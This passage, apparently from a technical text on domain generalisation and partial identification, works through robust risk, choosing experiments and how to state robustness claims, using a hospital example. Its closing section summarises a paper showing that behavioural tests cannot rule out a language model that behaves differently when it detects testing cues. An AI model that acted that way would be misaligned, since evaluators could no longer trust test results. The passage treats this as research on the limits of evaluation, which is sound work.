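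Results from 2026 are more mixed. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports accuracies on PACS, a set of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches where each style in turn serves as the test domain. ERM averaged 83.8% and invariant risk minimisation 81.1%, with most of the difference coming from the sketches. Some newer methods beat ERM. Fishr, which makes the variance of the training gradients similar across domains, averaged 85.5%, and the best method averaged 87.3%.

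Londschien and colleagues found small gains in intensive care, where other methods had shown little benefit over simple baselines. With a suitable $\gamma$, anchor regression and a version based on decision trees reduced the squared error in predicting a measure of kidney function by about 1% to 3% in some of the databases. Gains of this size can still matter, because in several databases a model trained only on local patients would have needed about twice as many patients to match the improved predictor. But error varied between databases by much more than these gains.

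*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models, holding out one dataset at a time. For one model, accuracy was 8.4 percentage points lower than under the usual test. Seven standard remedies changed accuracy on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. Removing the directions that identify a prompt's dataset lowered accuracy the most, because they overlap with the directions that indicate whether the prompt is malicious.

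There are several possible reasons why ERM is so hard to beat. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two: the training environments usually don't identify the invariant inputs, and even when they do, those inputs may predict poorly in a particular new domain. The benchmarks may also be a poor test of new shifts. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains within standard benchmarks cluster closely. A held-out domain may then resemble the training domains, leaving little for an invariance method to correct. If the held-out domain's shift instead lies entirely in unseen directions, anchor regression and least squares may deteriorate at about the same rate, as the linear theory showed earlier.

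### Holding out directions instead of environments

A benchmark result is easier to interpret if we know how much of the test shift was new. In the linear setting, this can be measured from inputs alone. After scaling each input to have a variance of 1 in the reference environment, calculate the held-out environment's average shift $\mu$ and the fraction of its squared length that lies outside the seen directions:

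$$\frac{\|\Pi_{\mathcal S^\perp}\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2},$$

where $\Pi_{\mathcal S^\perp}$ projects onto the unseen directions. A hospital whose patients score 2 higher on age and 1 higher on the substance has a fraction of 0.2. For one that differs only in the drug, the fraction is 1. If spreads differ too, the tester can make the same calculation with the matrices from step 1 of the algorithm.

The tester can hold out whole directions of shift. For example, if three of ten hospitals use a particular drug, the tester should leave all three out of training together, because leaving out just one would let the predictor learn from the other two. To tune the predictor, the tester should hold out a further direction within the training data and choose the settings that perform best on it, without using the final test data.

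A tester should vary the unseen share in two ways. The first is to mix test cases, as Kostin and colleagues did, which requires no new fitting and shows the share at which one predictor overtakes another. In the hospital table, the worst-case robust predictor overtakes the seen-shift one when about 29% of patients come from the hospital with the drug. An authority that expects fewer such patients, and cares about average error, would choose the seen-shift predictor. But mixing only averages two errors, so the tester should also withhold different numbers of directions from training and refit each time. The RPE1 experiment came close to this by varying the number of suppressed genes.

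The test report should give the error for each unseen share and each held-out direction, because an average over directions can hide a failure in one of them. The number of directions also limits how far the result generalises. Ten thousand cells from one suppression experiment give a precise estimate of the error for that shift, but they provide only one example of an unseen direction. The baselines should include tuned ERM, ridge regression and a constant prediction, so that readers can see whether a robust method does more than shrink its coefficients.

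This design can test a shift only if at least one environment has moved in that direction. The health authority's two hospitals differ only in age, so holding out the second would test an unseen age shift and show the risk of least squares rising from 1 to 2. It would not test the effect of a drug that changes the substance, because neither hospital has used one.

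## Narrowing the range

The range of a predictor's robust risk would not narrow however many patient records the health authority's two hospitals added. For the seen-shift robust predictor, it would stay at 1.2 to 4.44. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove a similar limit for any method that learns only from observations, in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. If two models fit the observations equally well but disagree about the results of 40% of possible interventions, any model a learner chooses must disagree with at least one of the two on at least 20% of interventions. Further observations don't lower this minimum unless they contain combinations of values that never occurred before.

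The authority can narrow the range by adding data from an environment in which the substance shifts, or by making a stronger assumption. If it only cares about one hospital, labelled records from that hospital may make the range unnecessary.

### One hospital where the substance moves

Suppose a third hospital is like the first, except that a drug raises every patient's substance level by 2. If its patients recover 1 day sooner on average, the effect of the substance is $b = -1/2 = -0.5$. The robust risk of every predictor is then a single number. The table uses an age coefficient of 1.1 and the earlier limits, where age may shift by 2 or the substance by 1.

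| Weight on the substance | Range before the third hospital | Robust risk once $b=-0.5$ is known |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.84 to 2.84 | 2.09 |
| 0.15 | 1.62 to 2.95 | 2.045 |
| 0.4 | 1.36 to 3.32 | 2.17 |
| 0.8 | 1.20 to 4.44 | 2.89 |

The best weight is now 0.15, but its robust risk is only 0.045 lower than that of a weight of 0. An authority that had already chosen a weight of 0 would gain little from changing its predictor. It would gain much more from learning that its current predictor's robust risk is 2.09, when it could previously guarantee only 2.84. If $b$ had turned out to be 0.8, changing the weight from 0 to 0.8 would have lowered the robust risk from 2.48 to 1.20.

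The third hospital can narrow the range even if its patients differ in age as well as in the substance. If they scored 2 higher on age, the authority could first subtract the known 2-day effect. But a hospital that differs only in age leaves the range unchanged.

A larger shift improves the precision of $b$ more than a proportional increase in the number of patients. Recovery times at the first hospital have a standard deviation of about 2 days. With 100 patients at each hospital, the difference in average recovery has a standard error of 0.28 days, and dividing by the shift of 2 gives a standard error of 0.14 for $b$. An estimate of −0.5 would then have a 95% interval of about −0.77 to −0.23, and the lowest worst-case robust risk over that interval is 2.44. If the drug raised the substance by only 0.1, the standard error of $b$ would be 2.8, and the authority would need 400 times as many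 patients for the same precision.

The calculation also requires that the drug affect recovery only through the substance. If the drug also reduced inflammation, the authority would wrongly credit that benefit to the substance. Randomly assigning the drug makes the two groups comparable but doesn't remove this problem.

### Choosing the next intervention

When several inputs have never moved, the authority has to decide which to move first. Kostin and colleagues suggest finding the compatible model that is most damaging to the current predictor and using it to choose the next intervention. They don't test the idea or spell out the steps. In their linear model, the most damaging unseen effects point the opposite way from the predictor's coefficients. Suppose the hospitals also record a second substance that has never moved, and the predictor gives the two substances weights of 0.8 and 0.3.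 The natural intervention would then move both together, in a ratio of 8 to 3.

This rule can't choose among the unseen directions when a predictor gives them no weight, because they are all equally damaging. Kostin and colleagues' own predictor gives those directions no weight when unseen shifts are large. The rule is more useful for least squares, the example they mention.

When an analyst has a separate limit for each effect, and the shift bound has no off-diagonal entries, the earlier formula for the robust risk gives a simpler guide. If the effect of an input lies between $-c$ and $c$, its weight $w$ is no larger than $c$ in size, and it may shift by up to $s$, then it contributes

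$$s^2(c+|w|)^2$$

to the width of the range. With $c = 1$ and $s = 1$, the first substance contributes 3.24. If the second may shift by 2, it contributes 6.76, so the authority should test it first despite its lower weight.

Judging an experiment by the upper end it would leave in the worst outcome would undervalue it. Whatever the trial found, it would reduce the width of the range to zero and let the authority avoid all regret. Yet if it found $b = -1$, the seen-shift predictor's robust risk would be 4.44, exactly its old upper end. Even with the best weight for $b = -1$, the authority could promise only 2.82, barely below the earlier 2.84.

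Maringgele and Etesami (2026), in *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, choose experiments by how much they are guaranteed to narrow the range of possible values, whatever the result. They call this guaranteed reduction in width the experiment's potency. In their example, a hidden cause affects both a treatment and an outcome, and they want to bound the probability that a person would have the outcome with the treatment but not without it. Observational data put this probability between 0 and 0.6. An experiment that treats everyone guarantees a width of at most 0.5, as does one that treats nobody. Doing both guarantees a width of at most 0.4.

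Finding the best set of experiments within a budget is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large problem. On random graphs and 11 benchmark networks, Maringgele and Etesami's two checks of the causal diagram narrowed the search by ruling out 50% to 88% of single experiments on average, without calculating any bounds. Their method also lets an analyst include assumptions as candidates, each with a cost, alongside the experiments. It handles only variables with finitely many values.

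The closest test of choosing interventions one at a time comes from Khanzadeh and colleagues, who look for differences between models' predictions rather than damage to a predictor. Their method starts with a list of candidate models that fit the observations. It finds the lowest-cost intervention for which two candidates predict different results, carries it out and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong result. It stops when the remaining candidates make the same predictions for every intervention within a cost limit. These candidates needn't be identical, but if the original list included the true model, they all predict the results of those interventions correctly.

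Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on image classifiers trained on coloured three-digit numbers, where the ink colour varied with the size of the digit. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images, but when a single digit was edited, their predictions differed from the shape-based labels 26% of the time. The method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify how a network read it. Choosing edits at random also produced valid certificates, because validity comes from the stopping rule, but it took a different number of edits.

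The certificates were sometimes wrong when the true model wasn't among the candidates. In one test, a network bypassed a step that every candidate relied on, and the procedure gave no warning. Twenty extra random edits exposed 69% of these void certificates, which is a reason to reserve some interventions for cases where the surviving models already agree.

Some interventions can eliminate more candidates than others. *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (2026) considers four variables in a chain. Each of the three links may run in either direction, giving eight candidates. Changing one of the middle variables leaves at most two candidates, while changing a variable at either end can leave four.

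Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues (2024), in *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem*, study how to choose places instead of inputs. They assume a known limit on how far a policy's effect can differ between any two sites. When these limits are large enough, the experimental sites that minimise the largest regret are those that minimise the sum of the limits between each policy site and its nearest experimental site. They solve a problem with 41 sites in seconds.

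A site with a small total can still be a poor guide to one of the hospitals. Suppose the effect at site A could differ from the effects at three hospitals by up to 1, 1 and 6, and the effect at site B could differ from each by up to 3. The rule selects A because its total is 8, compared with 9 for B. An authority that needs an acceptable result at every hospital might prefer B. None of these methods selects experiments by their effect on robust risk, so the proposal of Kostin and colleagues still needs a direct test.

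### How many environments are enough

In the linear model, how much the environments narrow the range depends on how many independent directions they vary in. A single well-designed experiment could cover several directions, while fifty hospitals that differ only in patient age cover one. Results from theories that don't assume linearity vary greatly depending on how the environments are chosen.

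In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) assume that training environments are a random sample from a family. They define a domain shattering dimension, which determines how many environments a learner needs, and show that it is closely related to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. Any set of classifiers that can be learned from random examples in one environment can also be learned across randomly chosen environments.

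This result doesn't carry over to worst-case shifts, because a random sample supports a claim about most environments like those sampled, and a worst-case claim must cover all of them. Suppose 1% of hospitals use the drug. A random sample of 100 hospitals has a 37% chance of missing all of them, and it takes a sample of about 300 to lower that chance to 5%. A predictor that failed only where the drug was used would succeed at 99% of hospitals, yet its robust risk would be high. If no hospital adopts the drug until after training, even a complete survey of hospitals would miss it.

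*Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, October 2026) drops the random sampling and lets an adversary choose both the training and the target environments. No number of training environments can then guarantee a low error in the target, because the adversary can make all the training environments identical and the target completely different. The paper therefore proves a weaker, competitive guarantee. The training data rule out every classifier whose error is too high in any training environment, and the learner must do nearly as well in the target as the worst classifier that remains. If any remaining classifier fails badly in the target, the guarantee allows the learner to fail badly too.

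Both bounds below require at least one classifier in the set to have low error in every training environment. With $k$ environments and a VC dimension of $d$, the learner needs about $kd$ labelled examples in the worst case, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the comparison also includes classifiers that fail in a small share $\gamma$ of the environments, about $d/\gamma$ examples are enough. For 100 hospitals and a share of 5%, this reduces the requirement from $100d$ to $20d$. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the learner may only have to match a worse classifier.

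The order in which environments become available matters too. In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) study a learner that sees the correct answer for every input in a growing region and must work out the rule for all inputs, such as one trained on five-digit additions and tested on six-digit ones. They prove that if there are infinitely many inputs and more than two possible yes-or-no rules, no fixed amount of training is enough for every order.

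No single amount of data can work for every rule and order. Among any three yes-or-no rules, at least two give the same answer to each input, so some pair must agree on infinitely many inputs. If those inputs come first, the learner can see any number of them without telling the two rules apart. Similarly, the authority could collect data from a thousand hospitals with patients of different ages before finding one that uses the drug. Yang and colleagues conclude that a guarantee applies to a set of rules together with an order, not to the rules alone.

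Sample size within each environment also matters, but increasing it doesn't solve this problem. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives an upper bound on average error in new environments. More training data shrinks some terms in the bound, but not the term that measures how far the new environments differ from the old ones.

### A few labelled records from the target

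If the authority needs a predictor for only one known hospital, it can judge each candidate by how well it does there instead of considering every hospital that might exist. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin and colleagues study how a few labelled records from the target domain help with this choice.

The analyst starts with several sets of inputs that might predict the outcome in the same way in the source and target data. For skin cancer, one set might contain only causes of the disease, and another might add a symptom whose relation to the disease may have shifted. No amount of source data can show whether it has. The analyst therefore fits one linear predictor for each set to the plentiful source data and uses the target records to choose among them.

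The difference in target risk between a candidate and the best one is its margin. With $m$ candidates and $n_Q$ labelled target records, the records are enough to match the best candidate if the margins are at least about

$$\frac{\log m}{n_Q}.$$

This margin is 0.028 for 16 candidates and 100 target records, leaving out a constant. The result requires enough source data, bounded variables and a limited shift in the inputs. Even with only two candidates and unlimited source data, no algorithm can reliably come within a smaller margin of the better one. Simply choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the target records may require a margin of about $\sqrt{\log m/n_Q}$, which is 0.17 here.

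The algorithm needs a smaller margin because it can blend candidates. Suppose the target hospital raises the substance by 1, $b$ is zero, and the candidates give the substance weights of 0 and 0.8. Both have a target risk of 1.80, so choosing between them cannot lower the risk. Their average, which gives the substance a weight of 0.4, has a risk of 1.48.

The algorithm splits the target records in half. It uses one half to discard candidates that are too far from a predictor fitted only to target data, and falls back on that predictor if no candidate remains. This guards against doing worse than it would by ignoring the source data. It then uses the other half to repeatedly blend the remaining candidates and discard those far from the blend.

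If $b$ is −0.5 instead, the candidates' risks are 2.05 and 2.85. With normal distributions and 100 labelled patients, the standard error of the measured difference is about 0.27, so the records would usually show clearly that a weight of 0 is better. This would hold for that hospital, but a hospital that lowered the substance or changed something else would need its own check. The same records could also help with the worst case. The target is a new environment in which the substance has moved, so comparing its average recovery time with the first hospital's gives an estimate of $b$.

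Dwork and colleagues prove that a labelled target sample doesn't reduce the amount of source data needed in the worst case until the sample is almost large enough to train a classifier by itself. This is compatible with the seemingly more hopeful result of Kostin and colleagues, who use target labels to choose among predictors already fitted to plentiful source data, not to make up for missing source data.

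Target labels can also show how to combine parts of a prediction rule. In *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim give an example with three digits as inputs. The outcome is usually the last digit of $X_1 - X_2$ in the source and of $X_3 - X_2$ in the target. No set of inputs predicts the outcome in the same way in both, but both use subtraction. Someone who knows this, and knows which inputs the target uses, can learn subtraction from the source without any target data.

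Without that knowledge, the analyst can try all six ordered pairs of inputs. If the digits are independent and evenly spread, the correct pair predicts 91% of target outcomes and each of the others predicts less than 20%. The analyst could usually identify the correct pair from a dozen or so labelled records.

Learning longer combinations takes more target records. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim find that adaptation is fast when the number of steps in the shortest suitable combination grows no faster than the cube root of the number of target records, so eight times as many records allow about twice as many steps. In one experiment, their method learned to compute greatest common divisors by combining simpler operations, and it was almost as accurate as a predictor given the correct combination. The theory assumes that variables have finitely many values and that there are no hidden causes, so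 it doesn't cover the hospitals, where frailty is unrecorded. If the source has no operation matching part of the combination, the learner has to learn that part from target data.

### Assumptions that give a single number

An analyst who can't collect new data can still reduce the range to one value by assuming more. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* does this with a single training environment. If the noise is independent of the causal function's predictions, that function's average squared error is the same for high and low predictions. The paper relies on this property, which is also the basis of its CvM penalty.

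Other functions may also have the constant-error property, so the paper adds an orthogonality condition, which requires certain quantities to have an average product of zero. Under this condition and some technical ones, the causal function has the lowest risk of all functions with the property. Researchers can use the data to test whether a function has the constant-error property, but not to show that it describes what would happen under an intervention.

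In the hospital example, if all the variables are normally distributed, the least-squares predictor $(1.5, 0.8)$ has a constant average error and the lowest risk of any predictor. The method would therefore choose it for every value of $b$, even though the true effect of age is 1.

Suppose the authority combines the noise assumption with the known effect of age instead. The noise is uncorrelated with $x_1 + bx_2$ only if

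$$0.5 + b(0.8-b) = 0,$$

which leaves $b = -0.41$ or $b = 1.21$. A limit of 1 on the size of the effect then leaves only −0.41. This is close to −0.5, but only by luck, because the calculation would give the same answer if $b$ were really 0.8. The records from the first two hospitals would look the same in both cases.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate a predictor's risk in one target population from which there are inputs but no outcomes. They also allow the source outcomes to be incomplete, as when only some patients receive a follow-up test. Their four assumptions are:

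- Among source patients with the same inputs, having a recorded outcome is unrelated to what the outcome is.
- The outcome depends on the inputs in the same way in the source and the target (covariate shift).
- Every kind of source patient has some chance of having a recorded outcome.
- No kind of patient is too much more common in the target than in the source.

Together these give a single target risk. Suppose a predictor's average loss is 1 for mild cases and 4 for severe ones. In the source, 90% of cases are mild, and doctors follow up half of the mild cases but only a fifth of the severe ones. The average loss among patients with recorded outcomes is 1.13. Correcting for the missing outcomes gives a source risk of 1.3. If half the target's cases are severe, the target risk is 2.5.

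In tests on an intensive-care database, a refined version of this calculation followed the true target risk more closely than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. But Ulichney and Coston note that the available data can't directly test the first two assumptions and can only partly test the third.

The second assumption fails in the hospital example. Covariate shift would imply that least squares has an average squared error of 1 for every kind of patient, and so a risk of 1 at any hospital. An analyst who assumed it would get a precise estimate near 1, but the actual risk is 2.69 if a hospital raises the substance by 1 and $b$ is −0.5.

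### Spending a limited budget

Before paying for an experiment, the authority should look at inexpensive data. Blood tests from future hospitals can show whether the substance moves at all, and if it doesn't, there may be no need to learn $b$. Existing records from elsewhere may include a hospital where the substance moved.

If the authority is responsible for one known hospital, it should next buy labelled records from there. These records measure the risk at that hospital directly, and they can reveal changes that the linear model excludes, such as a treatment that shortens recovery without affecting either input. The authority would have to wait for the patients' outcomes, so it should keep using a cautious predictor until then.

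An authority responsible for many hospitals gets more from an experiment, because knowing $b$ gives the robust risk for every hospital within the shift bound. The authority should move the input that contributes most to the width of the range, as far as is safe, and include enough patients to measure the effect. If money remains, a second experiment in a different direction is usually more useful than repeating the first. The RPE1 gene data support this, since DRIG's worst error mostly fell as the training data covered more suppressed genes.

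When an experiment is impossible or unethical, limits based on medical knowledge are the next best choice. A doctor's belief that $b$ lies between 0 and 1 would lower the best guarantee from 2.84 to 1.54. But if $b$ is actually −0.5, the predictor chosen under that belief has a robust risk of 2.29, so the guarantee is false. The authority should therefore prefer wide limits that it can defend. Assumptions that identify a single value rank below such limits unless outside evidence supports them, because stronger assumptions are less credible, as Manski argues.

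Buying more records from the original two hospitals should come last, unless the effect of age is still too uncertain to use.

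## Writing and judging a robustness claim

Suppose the health authority adopts the seen-shift robust predictor, $1.1x_1 + 0.8x_2$, and announces that it is "robust, with error at most 1.2". The announcement is true if only patients' ages may shift, but if a drug may also change the substance, the error could be more than three times as large.

### Four claims in the same words

The announcement could mean any of these:

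- The predictor had a low error on the shifts that someone tested. At the second hospital, where patients score 2 higher on age, its risk is 1.2.
- Its worst-case error is low over a stated set of shifts. If future hospitals differ from the first only in age, by up to 2 points, its robust risk is 1.2.
- Its worst-case error is low under every model that the training data allow. If the substance may also shift by up to 1 unit, and $\|\beta^\star\|$ is at most $\sqrt2$, the largest robust risk is 4.44, so the announcement is false.
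- No method could reach a lower worst-case error. This is true for age shifts alone. Once the substance may shift too, the predictor $(1.1, 0)$ does better, with a worst case of 2.84.

A claim about tested shifts needs outcomes from the test hospital for patients whose records weren't used to fit the predictor. It doesn't need a causal model, but it covers only the shifts that were tested.

Nobody can test every distribution in a stated set, so a claim about the whole set needs an argument that the data determine the worst case. The linear model provides one for age shifts. That argument fails if patients at a future hospital are also frailer, and the records from the first two hospitals would not reveal this failure in advance.

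To cover every model that fits the training data, the authority must also describe that set of models and assume some limit on the effects that the data do not determine.

Showing that no method could do better requires proving a lower bound, a value that every predictor's worst-case risk must equal or exceed. Outperforming a list of existing methods isn't enough, because an untested method might do better. Kostin and colleagues prove such a bound for linear predictors. Their bound is exact only for large unseen shifts. In the hospital example, when the substance may shift by 1, the general bound is 2.2, while a direct calculation gives 2.84.

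The authority could defend this version of its announcement:

> If a hospital differs from the first only in its patients' ages, by up to 2 points, the predictor's average squared error is at most 1.2. If the substance may also shift, by up to 1 unit, the largest average squared error could be anything from 1.2 to 4.44. The upper figure assumes that the squared effects of age and the substance add up to no more than 2. Neither figure applies to a hospital where both shifts occur at full size.

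The last sentence matters because of how the shift bound works. If $b = -1$ and a hospital's patients score 2 higher on age and 1 higher on the substance, the risk is 5.16, above the stated range.

### What a claim has to state

A reader can check a robustness claim only if it includes the items below. The right-hand column gives them for the seen-shift robust predictor.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
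| Shifts covered | Age by up to 2 or the substance by up to 1, relative to the first hospital; no change in frailty or inflammation |
| What the data identify | The risk at the first hospital (1.16) and the effect of age (1 day per point), but not the effect of the substance, $b$ |
| Assumptions that set the upper end | Effects are linear and the same everywhere; $b$ is between −1 and 1 day per unit |
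| Whole interval | 1.20 to 4.44 |
| Sampling error | A standard error of about 0.06 at each end, with 1,000 patients per hospital |
| How the interval moves | 1.29 to 2.89 if $b$ is between −0.5 and 0.5; 1.20 to 9.04 if it is between −2 and 2 |

People often leave out the last item, although it is the most useful for readers who doubt the assumptions. A reader who thinks $b$ could be as low as −2 can use it to find the relevant upper end without repeating the analysis.

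### Credit scores as a model of reporting

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) reports most of these items for a credit score, though it addresses missing outcomes rather than new shifts. A bank wants to know how accurately the score predicts default among all loan applicants, but it sees defaults only on the loans it funded. Applicants who were refused, or who turned down the bank's offer, may differ from borrowers with funded loans in ways the application form doesn't record.

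Let $\mu_1(x)$ be the default rate among funded applicants with recorded characteristics $x$. The assumption is that unfunded applicants with the same characteristics would have defaulted at a rate between

$$\underline{\Gamma}\,\mu_1(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \overline{\Gamma}\,\mu_1(x).$$

Setting both constants to 1 means assuming there are no relevant hidden differences. Suppose 2% of funded applicants of some kind default, and the bank doesn't fund 60% of applicants of this kind. If the constants are 1 and 2, the default rate among all applicants of this kind is between 2% and 3.2%.

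Rambachan and colleagues apply this to 372,346 applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded about a third of them. They keep the lower constant at 1 and raise the upper one. With no hidden differences, the score's mean squared error is 0.143. If unfunded applicants may be up to twice as likely to default, the error is between 0.138 and 0.182. They also bound the AUC, the chance that the score rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The AUC is 0.637 with no hidden differences and between 0.575 and 0.705 when the upper constant is 1.5.

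The squared errors are puzzling. The paper gives 0.143 as the error among funded loans too, but only 2% of those loans defaulted, so predicting no defaults would give an error of about 0.02. The figures are therefore more useful as an example of reporting than as evidence of how good the score is.

The most useful number in the paper is a breakdown value, the point at which a conclusion stops following from the data. With no hidden differences, the score's error is 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the rest. The ranges for the two groups widen as the upper constant rises, and they first meet when it reaches 1.69. We can therefore conclude that the score is less accurate for poorer applicants if we are sure that unfunded applicants are at most 1.5 times as likely to default, but not if we think they might be twice as likely.

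Comparing the two ranges directly is fair here because hidden differences in one income group don't restrict those in the other. The same comparison wouldn't be fair for the ranges of two predictors for the same patients.

The breakdown value still depends on the lower constant. Keeping it at 1 assumes that unfunded applicants are never safer than funded ones, but those who turned the bank down for a competitor's better offer could well be safer. Allowing for this would widen both ranges, and they might then meet before 1.69. Rambachan and colleagues also show how to derive limits from a related outcome, such as defaults on other loans, or from the random assignment of cases to decision makers, so the constants don't have to be guesses.

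The health authority can also report a breakdown value. Suppose it accepts a robust risk of up to 3. The seen-shift robust predictor stays within this limit if the size of $b$ is at most 0.54, and the predictor that ignores the substance stays within it if the size of $b$ is at most 1.08. The authority can then ask a doctor whether the substance could speed up recovery by more than 0.54 days per unit, which is much easier to answer than a question about the length of $\beta^\star$.

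### Sampling error around the ends

The ends of an identified range are estimates. *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) distinguishes a confidence interval that has a 95% chance of containing the whole range from one that has a 95% chance of containing the true value. The first is usually wider.

In the earlier survey, 40% of people said yes, 40% said no and 20% didn't answer, so the true share of yes is between 40% and 60%. With 1,000 people, each end has a standard error of 1.55 percentage points. To cover the whole range with 95% confidence, we extend each end by 1.96 standard errors, which gives 37.0% to 63.0%. To cover only the true share, 1.64 standard errors are enough, which gives 37.5% to 62.5%. The true share can't be close to both ends when they are 20 points apart, so sampling error can realistically make the interval miss it at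 only one end. We can therefore allow the full 5% risk of error at each end. As Stoye (2007) shows in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, a 90% interval for the range is a 95% interval for the true value.

This shortcut fails when the range is narrow. If everybody answers the survey, the two ends coincide and errors in both directions matter, so 1.64 standard errors give only 90% coverage. The interval would also become shorter when a few answers went missing, which makes no sense. Imbens and Manski therefore choose the multiplier $c$ by solving

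$$\Phi\!\left(c + \frac{\Delta}{s}\right) - \Phi(-c) = 0.95,$$

where $\Delta$ is the estimated width of the range, $s$ is the larger of the two standard errors and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The multiplier is 1.96 when the width is zero. It is already down to about 1.68 when the width equals one standard error.

Stoye found that their proof implicitly requires the estimate of the width to become extremely precise as the true width approaches zero. This condition holds for missing survey answers, but it can fail when the two ends are calculated separately. Stoye's alternative treats very small estimated widths as zero when it sets the multipliers. The resulting interval can be empty if the estimated lower end is far above the estimated upper end, which suggests that one of the assumptions is false.

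For the hospitals, if all the variables are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the true robust risk is about 1.10 to 4.54. With a hundred times as many patients, it would be 1.19 to 4.45. Both intervals assume a direct limit on $b$. A joint limit on the effects of age and the substance would make the upper end less certain, because any error in the estimated effect of age would change how large $b$ can be.

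An authority that only wants to state a maximum can avoid most of these complications by adding 1.64 standard errors to the estimated upper end. This gives a valid 95% limit however narrow the range is, because the true robust risk is never above the true upper end. Anyone who reports both ends should say which kind of interval they are using.

### Errors to look for

The first error to look for is an average presented as a worst case. Suppose the authority tests the seen-shift robust predictor at ten hospitals. Nine are like the second hospital, and one uses a drug that raises the substance by 1. If $b = -1$, the average risk is 1.52, but the risk at the hospital with the drug is 4.40. A single figure for many test environments may hide a failure like this. Even the highest of the ten risks covers only the shifts that occurred at those hospitals.

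People also mistake a narrow confidence interval for a narrow identified range. With 100,000 patients at the second hospital, the authority could report a risk of 1.2 with a 95% interval of 1.19 to 1.21. This interval is accurate for the second hospital but gives no information about $b$. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) warns that a single estimate with a narrow interval often conceals the assumptions behind it. A reader can tell whether a reported interval is an identified range by asking if more data of the same kind would keep narrowing it, because an identified range would hardly change.

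Comparisons between methods often go wrong because they give only the upper ends. With $b$ between −1 and 1, the upper end is 2.84 for a weight of 0 on the substance and 3.32 for a weight of 0.4, so the weight of 0 looks safer. But with $b$ between −0.3 and 0.3, the upper ends are 1.93 and 1.85, and the order is reversed. The order changes where the limit on $|b|$ is 0.4. Methods can't be ranked from a table of upper ends that gives neither the assumed limit nor results for other limits. The upper ends may also be too low if they come from a search, as with the neural method of Jalaldoust and colleagues.

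The hardest error to detect is choosing the robustness set after seeing the results. An authority that dislikes an upper end of 4.44 could decide that the substance will shift by at most 0.25, which lowers the upper end to 1.40, and nothing in the final report would look wrong. Two warning signs are a set that covers exactly the directions that varied in training and a report that doesn't explain where the shift sizes came from. The authority can guard against this error by recording the set before fitting anything and by publishing the upper end for several shift sizes.

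In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) describes how even honest researchers who can't credibly estimate the quantity that matters may report a precise estimate of a different one. Quoting 1.2 for age shifts when the question was about a drug fits this description.

### "The client needs a point"

When Manski presented early results on partial identification at a conference in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected: "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." In 2010, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, which predicts how US legislation will affect the federal budget, told Manski that Congress would probably be highly displeased if the office expressed uncertainty in its official predictions.

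Manski considers several reasons for giving the client a single number anyway. One is that the public can't cope with uncertainty, but he finds little evidence that this is true of people in general. Another is that a single number makes decisions simpler, which it does, but the decisions may be worse if the number is wrong. He concludes that false precision is useful in a few limited settings at most. He suggests that the budget office publish a low and a high figure. If it must also give a single prediction, it can choose a point between them by a fixed convention.

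The main reply to the objection is that the width of a range shows how much work an assumption was doing. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends starting with what the data alone imply, then adding assumptions and reporting what each one changes. For the seen-shift robust predictor, with the same shifts as before, this gives:

| Assumption about $b$ | Robust risk |
|---|---|
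| None | 1.20 or more |
| Between −1 and 1 | 1.20 to 4.44 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 1.20 to 1.84 |
| Exactly 0.8, so the whole association is causal | 1.20 |

Ruling out negative values of $b$ lowers the upper end by 2.60. An authority that wants to promise a risk below 2 therefore relies mainly on the belief that the substance never speeds up recovery, and should look for evidence on that first. Someone who saw only the figure of 1.20 could not tell that the promise depends on this belief.

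An assumption can also fail for only some people. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* relaxes assumptions by letting a stated share of people violate them. If $b$ is 0.8 for 90% of patients and −1 for the rest, the robust risk is about 1.52.

Whether a range is useful depends on the decision. An upper end of 4.44 is low enough if the authority can accept a risk of 5, but not if it can accept only 3. Hausman was right that a client has to act, but a client can choose an option using a range and a decision rule such as minimax regret. Some ranges give little information, such as the range of 0 to 95.75% for the classifier's error in the earlier example of the two clinics. Even that range would have been a better basis for a decision than the single figure of 18.6%, which came from leaving a hidden cause out of the diagram.

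### Behavioural tests of language models

Developers often test a language model on a large set of prompts and treat good behaviour as evidence that the model is aligned, meaning that it follows the intended norms in general. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this step as an identification problem. An alignment hypothesis, in this paper, specifies how a model behaves in every possible interaction. The main theorem makes three assumptions:

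- The tests cover a finite set of interactions, which is only part of what could happen.
- The possible hypotheses include models whose behaviour depends on cues that go with testing, such as the format of a prompt.
- At least two hypotheses agree on every tested interaction and differ elsewhere.

Every possible test result then has the same probability under those two hypotheses, so no way of scoring the tests can distinguish them, and neither can repeating the tests. The hypotheses are observationally equivalent, like the different accounts of recovery for the two hospitals.

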